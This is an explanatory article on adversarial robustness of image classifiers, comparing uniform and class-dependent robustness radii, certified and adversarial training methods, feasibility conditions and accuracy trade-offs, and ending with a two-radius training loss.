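# Strict and loose robustness criteria in a single model

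## What a robustness guarantee promises and how it can differ by class

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an accurate classifier output the wrong class. Adversarial robustness is the study of these failures and how to prevent them. Its basic tool is the robustness criterion, which requires a model's decision to stay acceptable for every change to the input up to a stated size. A criterion is strict if it covers large changes and loose if it covers only small ones.

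Most work applies one robustness criterion to every mistake. *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* (Wang, Eykholt and colleagues, 2020) uses road signs to show why an engineer might want more than one. If a self-driving car's classifier reads a 40 speed-limit sign as a 30, the car drives at the wrong speed. If it reads a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, the car stops suddenly. The engineer could accept a loose criterion for the first confusion and insist on a strict one for the second, within the same network. The two speed-limit signs also look far more alike than either looks like a stop sign, so the less harmful confusion is harder to rule out. The way engineers state the criteria and train the model determines whether it can meet both, and how much accuracy it saves or loses by doing so.

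### Scores, radius and margin

A neural-network classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and computes a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. Each pixel has three colour values, so a CIFAR-10 classifier receives 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores.

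*Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that lies within a distance ε of an original image and receives a label other than that image's true class. Researchers most often measure this distance, the radius of the criterion, in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A radius of 8/255 therefore allows an attacker to move each value by up to 8 steps, about 3 per cent of the full range, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attacker can change all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image at once, each in its own direction.

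This measure is more convenient than accurate. Zhang and Evans concede that such distances capture perceptual similarity poorly, and that small geometric transformations of an image can also produce adversarial examples. The radius also has a sensible upper limit, since a large enough change alters an image's true label. Partly for this reason, *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses a radius of 8/255 for colour images but only 3/255 for greyscale images of kidney cells.

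The margin between two classes is the score of the true class minus the score of another class. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets a score of 5.0 for "dog", 4.2 for "cat" and −1.0 for "car". The margin is 0.8 against "cat" and 6.0 against "car", and with ten classes there are nine such margins for each image. The predicted label is correct when all nine are positive. Robustness concerns the worst-case margin, the lowest value that a margin takes anywhere within the radius. Writing f_i(x) for the score of class i on input x, the worst-case margin of true class i against class j is

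m(i, j, ε) = the minimum of f_i(x′) − f_j(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The minimum margin within radius ε can only fall or stay level as ε grows, because a larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does. For a neural network, the exact minimum is generally impractical to compute. An attack gives an upper bound on it by finding an input within the radius where the margin is low, and a proof gives a lower bound by showing that the margin never drops below a certain value.

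### How networks become robust

Adversarial training takes the attacker's side of this problem and puts it inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for the change to the image, y for the true class and L for the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. To approximate the maximum, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step: it computes in which direction each colour value should move to raise the loss, and moves each by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, moves the image back to the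 region's edge. The network then trains on the altered images.

Adversarial training supports only the claim that the network withstood the attacks someone tried. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the resulting losses clustered tightly. This supports the conjecture but does not prove that no stronger adversarial example exists elsewhere. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a case where PGD missed one. They attacked a small network's classification of a handwritten eight at a radius of 0.1 (on the 0-to-1 scale), using 200 PGD steps and ten random restarts, and the label did not change. An exhaustive search of the same region found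 a version that the network labelled "two".

Certified training aims to prove that a network is robust. The interval method of Gowal and colleagues replaces each colour value with the range from ε below it to ε above it, and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. In a linear layer, it multiplies the midpoints of the ranges by the weights and the half-widths by the weights' absolute values. For an increasing activation function, it only has to apply the function to the two ends of each range. The result is a lowest and a highest possible score for each class. If the lowest score of the true class exceeds the highest score of every other class, no change within the radius ε can alter the label, whatever method the attacker uses.

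The method's weakness is that its ranges can be much too wide. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers, a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, and computes the true class's score as 2a − b and a rival's score as a − b. The true class scores at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the rival scores at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. These bounds are equal, so the proof fails, even though the margin between the scores is a, which is always at least 0.4. The first bound assumes b = 0.3 and the second assumes b = 0.1, which cannot both be true of the same image. Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the two scores inside the last layer before taking bounds. Looseness from earlier layers remains, and for an arbitrary network it can make the bounds useless. They therefore train on the bounds themselves, starting with a radius of zero and raising it slowly while the loss shifts from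 ordinary accuracy towards worst-case scores. This produces a network whose bounds are tight.

Randomized smoothing obtains a guarantee by running a classifier on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and outputting the class that gets the most votes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses Gaussian noise. When an attacker shifts the image slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies largely overlaps with the old one, so the shares of the vote cannot change much. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes this argument using a distance between noise distributions and a function that converts a share of the vote into a distance. The more lopsided the vote, the farther the image can move before the answer could change, so each image gets its own certified radius.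 The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and holds only with high probability because the program estimates the vote from a finite sample.

### Clean error and verified error

Suppose a network is tested on ten images at one radius. It mislabels two of them before anyone alters them, so its clean error is 20 per cent. An attacker finds changes within the radius that make it mislabel three more, which raises the error under attack to 50 per cent. A verifier, a program that computes bounds of the kind just described, proves that four of the remaining five are safe. The verified error is the share of images without a proof of correct classification throughout the radius, which here is 60 per cent. The attack and the proof both failed on the last image, so the true worst-case error is either 50 or 60 per cent. Only a better attack or a better verifier can settle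 which.

Verified error thus depends on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes on each image, fell back on a cruder approximation if time ran out, and counted an image as vulnerable if both failed. Wang and colleagues used only interval bounds. For a small network under certified training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they report a clean error of 57.10 per cent and a verified error of 69.92 per cent, so about 30 images in 100 were proved robust. After ordinary training, the same kind of network mislabels just under 22 per cent of unaltered images. These results are from 2020 and a four-layer network, but they show how much accuracy a network could lose when trained for proofs at one large radius.

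### One radius for every pair of classes

The criterion in all these experiments is a uniform guarantee. For an image x of true class i, it requires

f_i(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every class j ≠ i and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

In terms of worst-case margins, m(i, j, ε) must be positive for all j, with the same ε each time.

Raising that ε still has serious drawbacks, even when no proof is required. In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues presented SORA, a low-compute form of adversarial training that attacks each image in a single step and adjusts the step size during training. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at four radii with both SORA and N-FGSM, a rival single-step method that starts each attack from larger random noise. PGD-10 in the table is a ten-step PGD attack.

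| Training radius | SORA, clean accuracy | SORA, accuracy under PGD-10 | N-FGSM, clean accuracy | N-FGSM, accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.85% | 66.86% | 87.40% | 66.44% |
| 8/255 | 79.90% | 48.64% | 79.05% | 48.73% |
| 12/255 | 72.18% | 37.32% | 69.36% | 37.54% |
| 16/255 | 67.66% | 27.12% | 61.20% | 29.23% |

Clean accuracy falls by 20 percentage points from the smallest radius to the largest with SORA, and by 26 with N-FGSM. The same architecture without any defence correctly classifies 92.94 per cent of unaltered images, but it classifies none correctly under PGD-10 at 8/255.

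The paper does not give the test radius for the table's figures on accuracy under attack, but most likely each model faced PGD-10 at its own training radius. In a separate test, the SORA model trained at 8/255 kept 62.72 per cent accuracy under PGD at 5/255 and 43.97 per cent at 9/255. Its 48.64 per cent in the table falls between the two, as expected for a test at 8/255. If so, the figures fall as the training radius grows because the attack grows too, not because training at a large radius makes a network weaker. The 8/255 model kept only 14.17 per cent accuracy when the attack reached 17/255, while the model trained at 16/255 kept 27.12 per cent against an attack of about that size. Training at the larger radius therefore gives more protection but lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

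Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. Under AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of attacks, the SORA model trained at 8/255 scores 43.83 per cent at that radius, nearly five points less than under PGD-10. Clean accuracy alone can make training at a large radius seem to have almost no drawback. ATAS, a third single-step method in the same comparison, still classifies 83.89 per cent of unaltered images correctly when trained at 16/255, but its accuracy under PGD-10 is 8.86 per cent.

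### A radius for each pair of classes

The accuracy that a uniform guarantee costs does not come evenly from all classes. The certified network of Wang and colleagues labelled dogs as cats 33.53 per cent of the time and as cars 7.48 per cent of the time. A class-dependent guarantee allows the requirement to follow this unevenness. It gives each ordered pair of classes its own radius ε(i, j), where i is the true class and j the wrong one, and requires

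f_i(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every class j ≠ i and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε(i, j).

For the road signs, an engineer might set ε(40, 30) = 2/255 and ε(40, stop) = 8/255 (the numbers are only for illustration). Within 2/255 of the original picture, the guarantee excludes both mistakes. Between 2/255 and 8/255, it allows the classifier to label the sign "30" but not "stop", because the score for "40" must still be higher than the score for "stop".

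The order of the classes matters. Zhang and Evans point out that labelling a malicious program as benign does more harm than the reverse, so an engineer could well choose a larger radius for the first mistake than for the second. A common simplification is to sort the classes into class groups and use a large radius for mistakes between groups and a small one for mistakes within a group. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of different classes. If the two groups are animals and vehicles, 48 pairs are between groups and 42 are within a group, so a loose criterion within groups relaxes nearly half of the requirements, including those between dogs and cats.

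A model that meets a uniform guarantee at the largest radius in the table of ε(i, j) also meets the class-dependent guarantee, so the class-dependent guarantee is never harder to satisfy than that uniform one. A model that meets the class-dependent guarantee also meets a uniform guarantee at the smallest radius. Even so, a given training method may not find a more accurate network when some of the radii are loosened, and only experiments can show how much accuracy it regains.

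Zhang and Evans treat classes unequally in a different way, which is easy to confuse with this one. They keep a single radius for all pairs and record the harm of each mistake in a cost matrix, which sets how heavily training penalises a missing guarantee for that pair. Suppose a verifier can show that an image of a 40 sign is safe from "30" up to 3/255 and from "stop" up to 8/255. With the pair of radii above, the image passes. With a single radius of 8/255, a cost of 1 for "30" and a cost of 10 for "stop", it fails on "30" and adds 1 to the total cost. Training still pushes the guarantee for "30" towards 8/255, though with less force than it would for "stop". A smaller radius therefore removes part of a requirement, while a lower weight only makes it less urgent. The two approaches coincide when a cost is zero, because the pair then drops out of the robustness requirement, as it would with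 a radius of zero. Wang and colleagues see their approach as orthogonal to that of Zhang and Evans largely because they want to relax conditions that no network can satisfy, and a positive weight leaves those conditions in place.

Neither approach specifies how to choose the numbers. Wang and colleagues set radii by similarity and argue that mistakes between similar classes usually do less harm, which is often plausible for speed limits. Zhang and Evans mention a case that suggests the opposite, in which a classifier labels a rare cancerous lesion benign. If cancerous and benign lesions look alike, setting radii by similarity gives this pair a small radius, while setting them by harm gives it a large one.

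## When strict and loose criteria can both be met

Before training, an engineer can ask whether any classifier could satisfy a given table of radii. One exists if images of different classes lie far enough apart, although finding it is much harder than knowing that it exists. Otherwise, no training method will help and the table has to change.

### Permitted and forbidden labels

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a single radius for all classes is feasible when the classes are far enough apart. The conditions below cover a table of radii. They follow from the definition of the guarantee but are not a published theorem.

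The guarantee forbids label j at every point within ε(i, j) of an example of class i. A point near several examples can therefore have several labels forbidden. Since a classifier has to give every point a label, it can meet the guarantee only if every point has at least one permitted label.

In the simplest case, the same radius ε applies to every image, so every point within ε of a cat image must be labeled "cat" and every point within ε of a dog image must be labeled "dog". A model can meet these requirements exactly when images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. If a cat image and a dog image are 2ε apart or less, the point halfway between them lies within ε of both, and no label satisfies both requirements. If all images of different classes are farther apart than that, no point lies within ε of two classes.

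With class groups, the halfway point gives two conditions. Images from different groups must be more than twice the strict radius apart, but images of different classes within a group need only be more than twice the loose radius apart.

A classifier that gives every point the label of its nearest example shows that these conditions are enough. Suppose it labels a point "cat" because of a cat image at distance a, but "cat" is not allowed there because a dog image lies at distance b ≤ ε(dog, cat). The cat image is the nearest, so a ≤ b. The two images are then at most a + b ≤ 2b ≤ 2ε(dog, cat) apart, which contradicts the assumption that they are farther apart than that. The argument works for any number of different radii, as long as ε(i, j) = ε(j, i) for every pair.

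### Three images on a line

Suppose each image has a single pixel, so images are points on a line. A cat lies at 0, a dog at 3 and a truck at 12. A uniform radius of 4 requires the label "cat" from −4 to 4 and the label "dog" from −1 to 7. Both requirements apply between −1 and 4, so no classifier can meet them. Because the cat and the dog are 3 apart, any uniform radius must be below 1.5.

Now let the radius be 4 between animals and vehicles and 1 between cats and dogs. Each stretch of the line keeps at least one label:

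| Position | Permitted labels |
|---|---|
| from −4 to just below −1 | cat, dog |
| from −1 to 1 | cat |
| between 1 and 2 | cat, dog |
| from 2 to 4 | dog |
| from just above 4 to 7 | cat, dog |
| between 7 and 8 | cat, dog, truck |
| from 8 to 16 | truck |

A classifier with two boundaries satisfies the table if it switches from "cat" to "dog" somewhere between 1 and 2, and from "dog" to "truck" somewhere between 7 and 8. The strict radius could rise to just under 4.5, since the dog and the truck are 9 apart, and the loose radius could rise to just under 1.5. The largest possible uniform radius is also just under 1.5, so using two radii triples the protection against confusing animals with trucks without reducing the protection against confusing cats with dogs.

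### A table that no classifier can satisfy

When harm determines the radii, ε(i, j) and ε(j, i) often differ. With only two classes, the images must be more than ε(i, j) + ε(j, i) apart. If a malicious program and a benign one are 10 apart, the engineer can choose a radius of 8 against labelling the malicious program benign and a radius of 1 against the reverse mistake, which moves the boundary closer to the benign program.

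With three classes, checking each pair separately is no longer enough. Suppose one image each of classes A, B and C is at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 10, measured in straight-line distance. Label B is forbidden within 6 of A, label C within 6 of B, and label A within 6 of C. The three reverse radii are 1. Every pair passes the check, since 6 + 1 is less than 10. But the centre of the triangle is about 5.8 from each corner, so all three labels are forbidden there.

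Labelling the centre as a fourth class, D, does not resolve the conflict, even if the radii against that mistake are small. The guarantee as defined through scores still requires A's score to exceed B's at the centre, B's to exceed C's and C's to exceed A's, which is impossible whatever score D gets. An engineer who sets radii by harm therefore has to check for such cycles. Radii based on similarity are normally the same in both directions and, by the nearest-example argument, cannot produce a cycle if every pair is far enough apart.

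### How far apart real images are

Yang and colleagues measured the distances in four standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). For every training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm and colour values between 0 and 1. Half the smallest such distance is the limit for a uniform radius.

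| Collection | Usual test radius | Smallest distance between classes | Limit for a uniform radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is about 54/255, so any uniform radius below half that, about 27/255, is feasible on the training images. A radius of 8/255 is well within this limit, even for cats and dogs. The limit for SVHN is only about 12/255, so a uniform radius of 16/255 would be impossible.

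The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images that appear twice with different labels. SVHN has one, labelled "one" and "five", and Restricted ImageNet has three, including one labelled "cat" and "dog". Because the distance between duplicates is zero, no classifier can get both copies right, even without an attacker. The overlap between classes in these datasets comes from a few labelling errors.

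To prove that separation is sufficient, Yang and colleagues construct a classifier that picks the class whose nearest example is closest to the input. Moving an input by r changes its distance to each class by at most r. An image of a cat starts at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class, so after the move it is at most r from the cats and at least r from the others. These distances can tie if the separation is exactly 2r, so it has to be slightly larger. The classifier's rule doesn't depend on r, so the same classifier can satisfy a whole table of radii at once.

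The proof assumes that the classifier can be defined using the positions of all possible images in each class. A finite dataset contains only some of those images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs of images from different classes must be rare, since they found none between the training and test images either. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class is 0.220.

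Pixel distance between images is also a poor guide to which classes look alike. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image was 0.476, compared with 0.479 for the real labels. An average image is therefore almost as close to the nearest image of another class as it is to the nearest image overall.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, measured distances between classes in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. In CIFAR-10, the average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class is 8.22 for deer, 8.48 for birds, 9.93 for cats and 10.04 for dogs. At a radius of 4, birds and deer are the hardest pair to separate, followed by the pairs each forms with frogs.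 Cats and dogs are not among the hardest pairs, although Wang and colleagues found that their certified network labels a third of dogs as cats. Pixel distances do not explain this conflict, so it must come largely from what networks learn and how researchers train them.

### Why similar classes conflict in training

Wang and colleagues give two versions of their explanation. In one, the robustness regions of similar classes overlap when the radius is too large. In the other, only the estimates of those regions overlap. The first version does not hold for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, because regions of that size overlap only if the images are within 16/255 of each other, and the closest images of different classes are 54/255 apart.

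The second version can still be true, because it concerns scores. Interval bounds can be too loose to prove that "dog" scores higher than "cat", even if it does at every point in the region. Certified training then penalises a conflict that exists only in the bounds. This affects similar classes most, since their scores are already close and a small error in the bounds is enough to reverse their order.

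However, loose bounds cannot be the whole explanation, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy and computes no bounds. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, a large network correctly classified 93.81 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images after ordinary training and 83.51 per cent after adversarial training at 0.031. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93 per cent of its training images but only 43.51 per cent of the test images, so about half of its robustness did not carry over to new images.

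They also checked whether the network was too small. They trained the same architecture with access to the test images, which would invalidate an ordinary test, and it reached 100 per cent clean accuracy and 99.99 per cent accuracy under attack. Networks of this size can therefore represent a classifier that is robust on the CIFAR-10 test set, at least against PGD. This does not show whether the four-layer network of Wang and colleagues, which is far smaller, is large enough. There is also some theoretical reason to think that size matters. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need overparameterization, meaning more parameters than are needed to fit the training data. Its analysis assumes two classes, a finite set of possible classifiers and a condition on how the data are distributed in space.

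If poor generalization to new images is the main problem, standard remedies for it should help, and to some extent they do. Yang and colleagues tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They added it to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for the original and altered images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 48.58 to 52.32 per cent and the gap between training and test images narrowed from about 43 points to 26, while clean accuracy barely changed. On SVHN, with a weaker penalty, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.85 to 94.10 per cent and accuracy under attack from 54.37 to 62.41 per cent.

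At larger radii, training can fail even on the images it uses. To show this, Dai and colleagues calculated the lowest loss that any classifier could achieve on a given set of images. They link images of different classes whenever an attacker could turn all of them into the same altered picture. A classifier may answer with probabilities, but its probabilities for that picture add up to 1, so the linked images cannot share more than one full chance of correct classification. If p_v is the weight of image v in the data and q_v its chance of being classified correctly under attack, the best possible accuracy is

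the maximum of the sum of p_v q_v, with every q_v ≥ 0 and the q_v in each linked set adding up to at most 1.

A classifier sees three equally common images, each from a different class. If an attacker can make any two of them identical but never all three, each image can have a one-half chance of being classified correctly, so the best loss is 1/2. If the attacker can make all three identical, those chances can add up to at most 1, so the best loss rises to 2/3.

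On CIFAR-10, the best possible loss is 0 at ℓ2 radii of 1 and 2. The best certified models that Dai and colleagues found on a public leaderboard had losses of 0.6 and 0.8 at those radii. In a smaller test with images of planes, birds and ships, TRADES could not get its training loss much below 0.6 at a radius where the best possible loss was still near 0. Larger networks helped slightly at a radius of 1 but generally not at larger radii. However, the best possible losses are for a classifier that already knows every image in the dataset, so they show what is geometrically possible, not what a training method could learn from examples.

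Real conflicts appear once the radius is large enough. For the handwritten digits 1, 4 and 7, the lowest possible loss is 0.0045 at a radius of 2, 0.11 at 3 and 0.26 at 3.5. Nearly all of this loss comes from conflicts between pairs of images. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, Dai and colleagues counted 3 million linked sets of three images and 10 million of four, and none changed the computed bound. This is encouraging for engineers who check radii pair by pair, but the calculation used one radius for all classes, so it could not contain a cycle like the one in the triangle.

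Small differences can have large effects near the limit of feasibility. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) constructs three classes that an attacker can bring together at one point, which makes the best possible loss 2/3. As soon as one class moves slightly out of reach, the best loss drops to 1/3. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) examines what is achievable for other measures of loss.

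### When accuracy and robustness exclude each other

Even a perfect training method might face a trade-off on new images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 models for ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose classes include many dog breeds, and found that smaller changes fooled the more accurate models. On one of its fitted curves, the size of the adversarial change falls by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent. One possible reason is that some classes are similar, so a model gains accuracy by reacting to finer differences between dogs, but an attacker can then fool it with a smaller change.

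Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that such a trade-off can be unavoidable. Their artificial data have two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the class with probability p, say 0.95, and the opposite class otherwise. Many weak features each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +η or −η, depending on the class. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of many nearly always predicts it correctly.

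Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.04. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected value is four standard deviations on the correct side of zero. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.08 can move that value to the same distance on the wrong side, and a classifier that relies on the average then fails almost every time. This attack cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, but that feature is right only 95 per cent of the time.

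Under the theorem, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy under attack of at most δp/(1 − p), if the ℓ∞ radius is at least 2η. With p = 0.95, clean accuracy of 99 per cent limits accuracy under attack to 19 per cent, and clean accuracy of 96 per cent limits it to 76 per cent. More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. The limit depends on the strong feature being unreliable (p below 1) and on the large radius. In the illustration, an attack of 0.01 leaves the average three standard deviations on the correct side, so it is still right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If cats and dogs differ mainly in weak features while cats and trucks differ in strong ones, loosening the criterion only between cats and dogs would recover most of the accuracy.

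Yang and colleagues reply that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because the normal distributions of Tsipras and colleagues overlap, whereas the classes of real images they measured are well separated. The measurements do not fully support this conclusion. If 50,000 samples were drawn from the distribution in the illustration and measured in the same way, samples of different classes would almost certainly all be more than 4 apart, or 50 times the attack radius of 0.08. By this measure they would be better separated than photographs, yet the theorem shows that no classifier is both robust and highly accurate on new samples. Measured separation rules out a conflict between robustness and accuracy on the images in a collection, but it is little evidence about images outside it.

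A robust classifier can also exist without being learnable in practice. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cites human vision as evidence that robust and accurate image classifiers are possible, but notes that a program may still be unable to learn one from data. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem describes a family of problems that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A learning algorithm can reach 100 per cent ordinary accuracy on each problem by using the sign of a single coordinate, but this does not imply that it could find the robust classifier.

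Two theoretical papers from 2026 measure the tradeoff differently. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how fast a learner's worst-case error can fall as the number of examples grows. Under its assumptions about the data, no single method achieves the fastest possible rate both on ordinary inputs and under attack for a certain range of radii. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, are more optimistic. For two classes and very flexible classifiers, they prove that the boundary of a robust classifier stays close to that of the most accurate one. The distance is at most of order √ε or ε, depending on how regular the most accurate classifier's boundary is. Reducing the radius from 8/255 to 2/255 would halve the √ε bound and divide the ε bound by four. These bounds limit how far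 the boundary moves, but the number of extra mistakes depends on how many images lie between the two boundaries.

### Radii that change the correct label

In the cases so far, the correct label stays the same throughout the radius. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when it changes. The paper defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change to an image x that would make people assign it to a different class. A model robust beyond ε*(x) keeps the old label on an image that now shows something else. The paper calls such an image an invariance adversarial example, because the model fails by not changing its prediction.

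They looked for such pictures in MNIST, the only vision task for which researchers could then train models that resist large changes. Their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the permitted radius. They also made some alterations by hand. An attempt succeeded if at least 70 per cent of the human labellers agreed on a new digit. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the program succeeded for 21 per cent of images and the manual method for 26 per cent. At 0.4, the rates were 37 and 88 per cent.

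One tested model had a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at a radius of 0.4. On images altered within that radius, it agreed with human labellers 60 per cent of the time for automatic alterations and 12 per cent for manual ones, which is no better than guessing. The proof behind the certificate was sound, but the criterion required the wrong answer on images where people now saw a different digit. The measured separation between classes in MNIST allows a uniform radius of up to 0.368, yet people already see a different digit in some images after a change of 0.3. A dataset contains only a tiny share of the images that people can recognise, so the distances between its images overstate the safe radius.

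No choice of a single radius fully solves the problem. In the ℓ2 norm, a little noise on every pixel can add up to a larger distance than redrawing the one stroke that distinguishes two digits. A radius small enough to exclude the new stroke also excludes some harmless noise, so the model may fail on that noise. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task.

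A table of radii, with one for each pair of classes, avoids some of the harm caused by a uniform radius. Suppose that a change of 5/255 were enough to turn a 40 speed-limit sign into an actual 30 sign. A uniform guarantee of 8/255 would force the classifier to keep labelling it "40". With a radius of 2/255 against "30" and 8/255 against "stop", the classifier could correctly switch to "30", and it would still not label the sign "stop" after any change of up to 8/255.

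## One network trained to two radii

In 2020, Wang and colleagues trained networks to meet two robustness radii, a strict one between groups of classes and a loose one within each group. Their method for a single network, Inter-Group Robustness Prioritization, replaces the loss used in ordinary certified training but keeps the architecture and the bound computation.

### Sorting the classes into groups

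An engineer can decide directly which classes the method treats as similar. In a patent application by the same researchers, *Adaptive robustness certification against adversarial examples*, Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2022) mention sorting classes by risk, regardless of what they look like. To form the groups for their experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a network with no robustness criterion, then clustered the classes by the weights of its last layer.

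The last layer holds one list of weights for each class. If h(x) is the list of numbers that reaches this layer, class i gets the score w_i · h(x) + b_i, where w_i is its list of weights and b_i a constant. The margin between classes i and j is therefore

(w_i − w_j) · h(x) + b_i − b_j.

When the lists w_i and w_j are nearly equal, the margin hardly depends on the image, which is a sign that the network barely separates the two classes. Agglomerative clustering starts with every class in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one is left. With cats, dogs, cars and trucks, it might first merge cats with dogs, then cars with trucks, and finally the two pairs. Undoing the last merge gives the two most dissimilar groups.

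On CIFAR-10, these groups are the six animals and the four vehicles. The grouping is less intuitive on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One group holds T-shirts, pullovers and coats, and the other holds trousers, dresses, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots. Separating shirts from T-shirts, pullovers and coats probably makes the strict criterion harder to meet. A network with uniform certified training at a radius of 0.3 puts 13.66 per cent of unaltered Fashion-MNIST images in the wrong group, which is about half of its clean error. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, mistakes between groups make up a quarter of the clean error.

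### A loss with two parts

For an image of true class y, Wang and colleagues write all the margins at once as C f(x), where f(x) is the list of scores and C is a specification matrix. Each row of C subtracts one wrong class's score from the true class's score. They then make two copies of the matrix. The outer matrix keeps only the rows for classes in other groups, and the inner matrix keeps only the rows for classes in the same group. For a cat, with the columns in the order cat, dog, car, truck, the matrices are:

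| Row | All classes | Outer matrix | Inner matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| dog | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| car | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| truck | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The training program computes a lower bound on each outer margin at the strict radius and on each inner margin at the loose radius. It feeds each set of bounds into the usual cross-entropy loss, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write in a form that depends only on the margins m_j:

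L = log(1 + the sum of exp(−m_j) over all wrong classes j).

The total loss is the sum of the outer and inner losses, weighted equally. An engineer who needs more than two levels of similarity can add a loss term for each additional level.

Suppose the bounds for one photograph of a cat are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Wrong class | Margin on the unaltered image | Worst case at 2/255 | Worst case at 8/255 |
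|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| car | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| truck | 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

Under a uniform guarantee at 8/255, the image fails because of "dog". The loss is log(1 + 4.95 + 0.45 + 0.27), or about 1.90. How hard training pushes each margin up depends on the size of its gradient, which is that margin's exponential divided by the total inside the logarithm. The gradient is 0.74 for "dog", 0.07 for "car" and 0.04 for "truck", so almost nine-tenths of the push goes into separating cats from dogs at 8/255.

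With two radii, the outer loss uses the margins 0.8 and 1.3, and the inner loss uses 0.2. All three are positive, so the image meets the class-dependent guarantee. Wider margins would still lower the loss, but the seemingly impossible −1.6 no longer dominates it.

Adding the two logarithmic losses is a reasonable way to combine the criteria. If a is the sum of the outer exponentials and b is the sum of the inner ones, a single loss over all the margins would be log(1 + a + b). The two separate losses add up to log((1 + a)(1 + b)), which is never smaller, so lowering their total lowers an upper bound on the single loss.

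Wang and colleagues state that the method in theory requires no more computation than ordinary certified training, because it still estimates each class's worst-case margin only once. This is true of the final margins, but the ranges in the earlier layers depend on the radius, so with interval bounds the program has to propagate two sets of ranges through the network.

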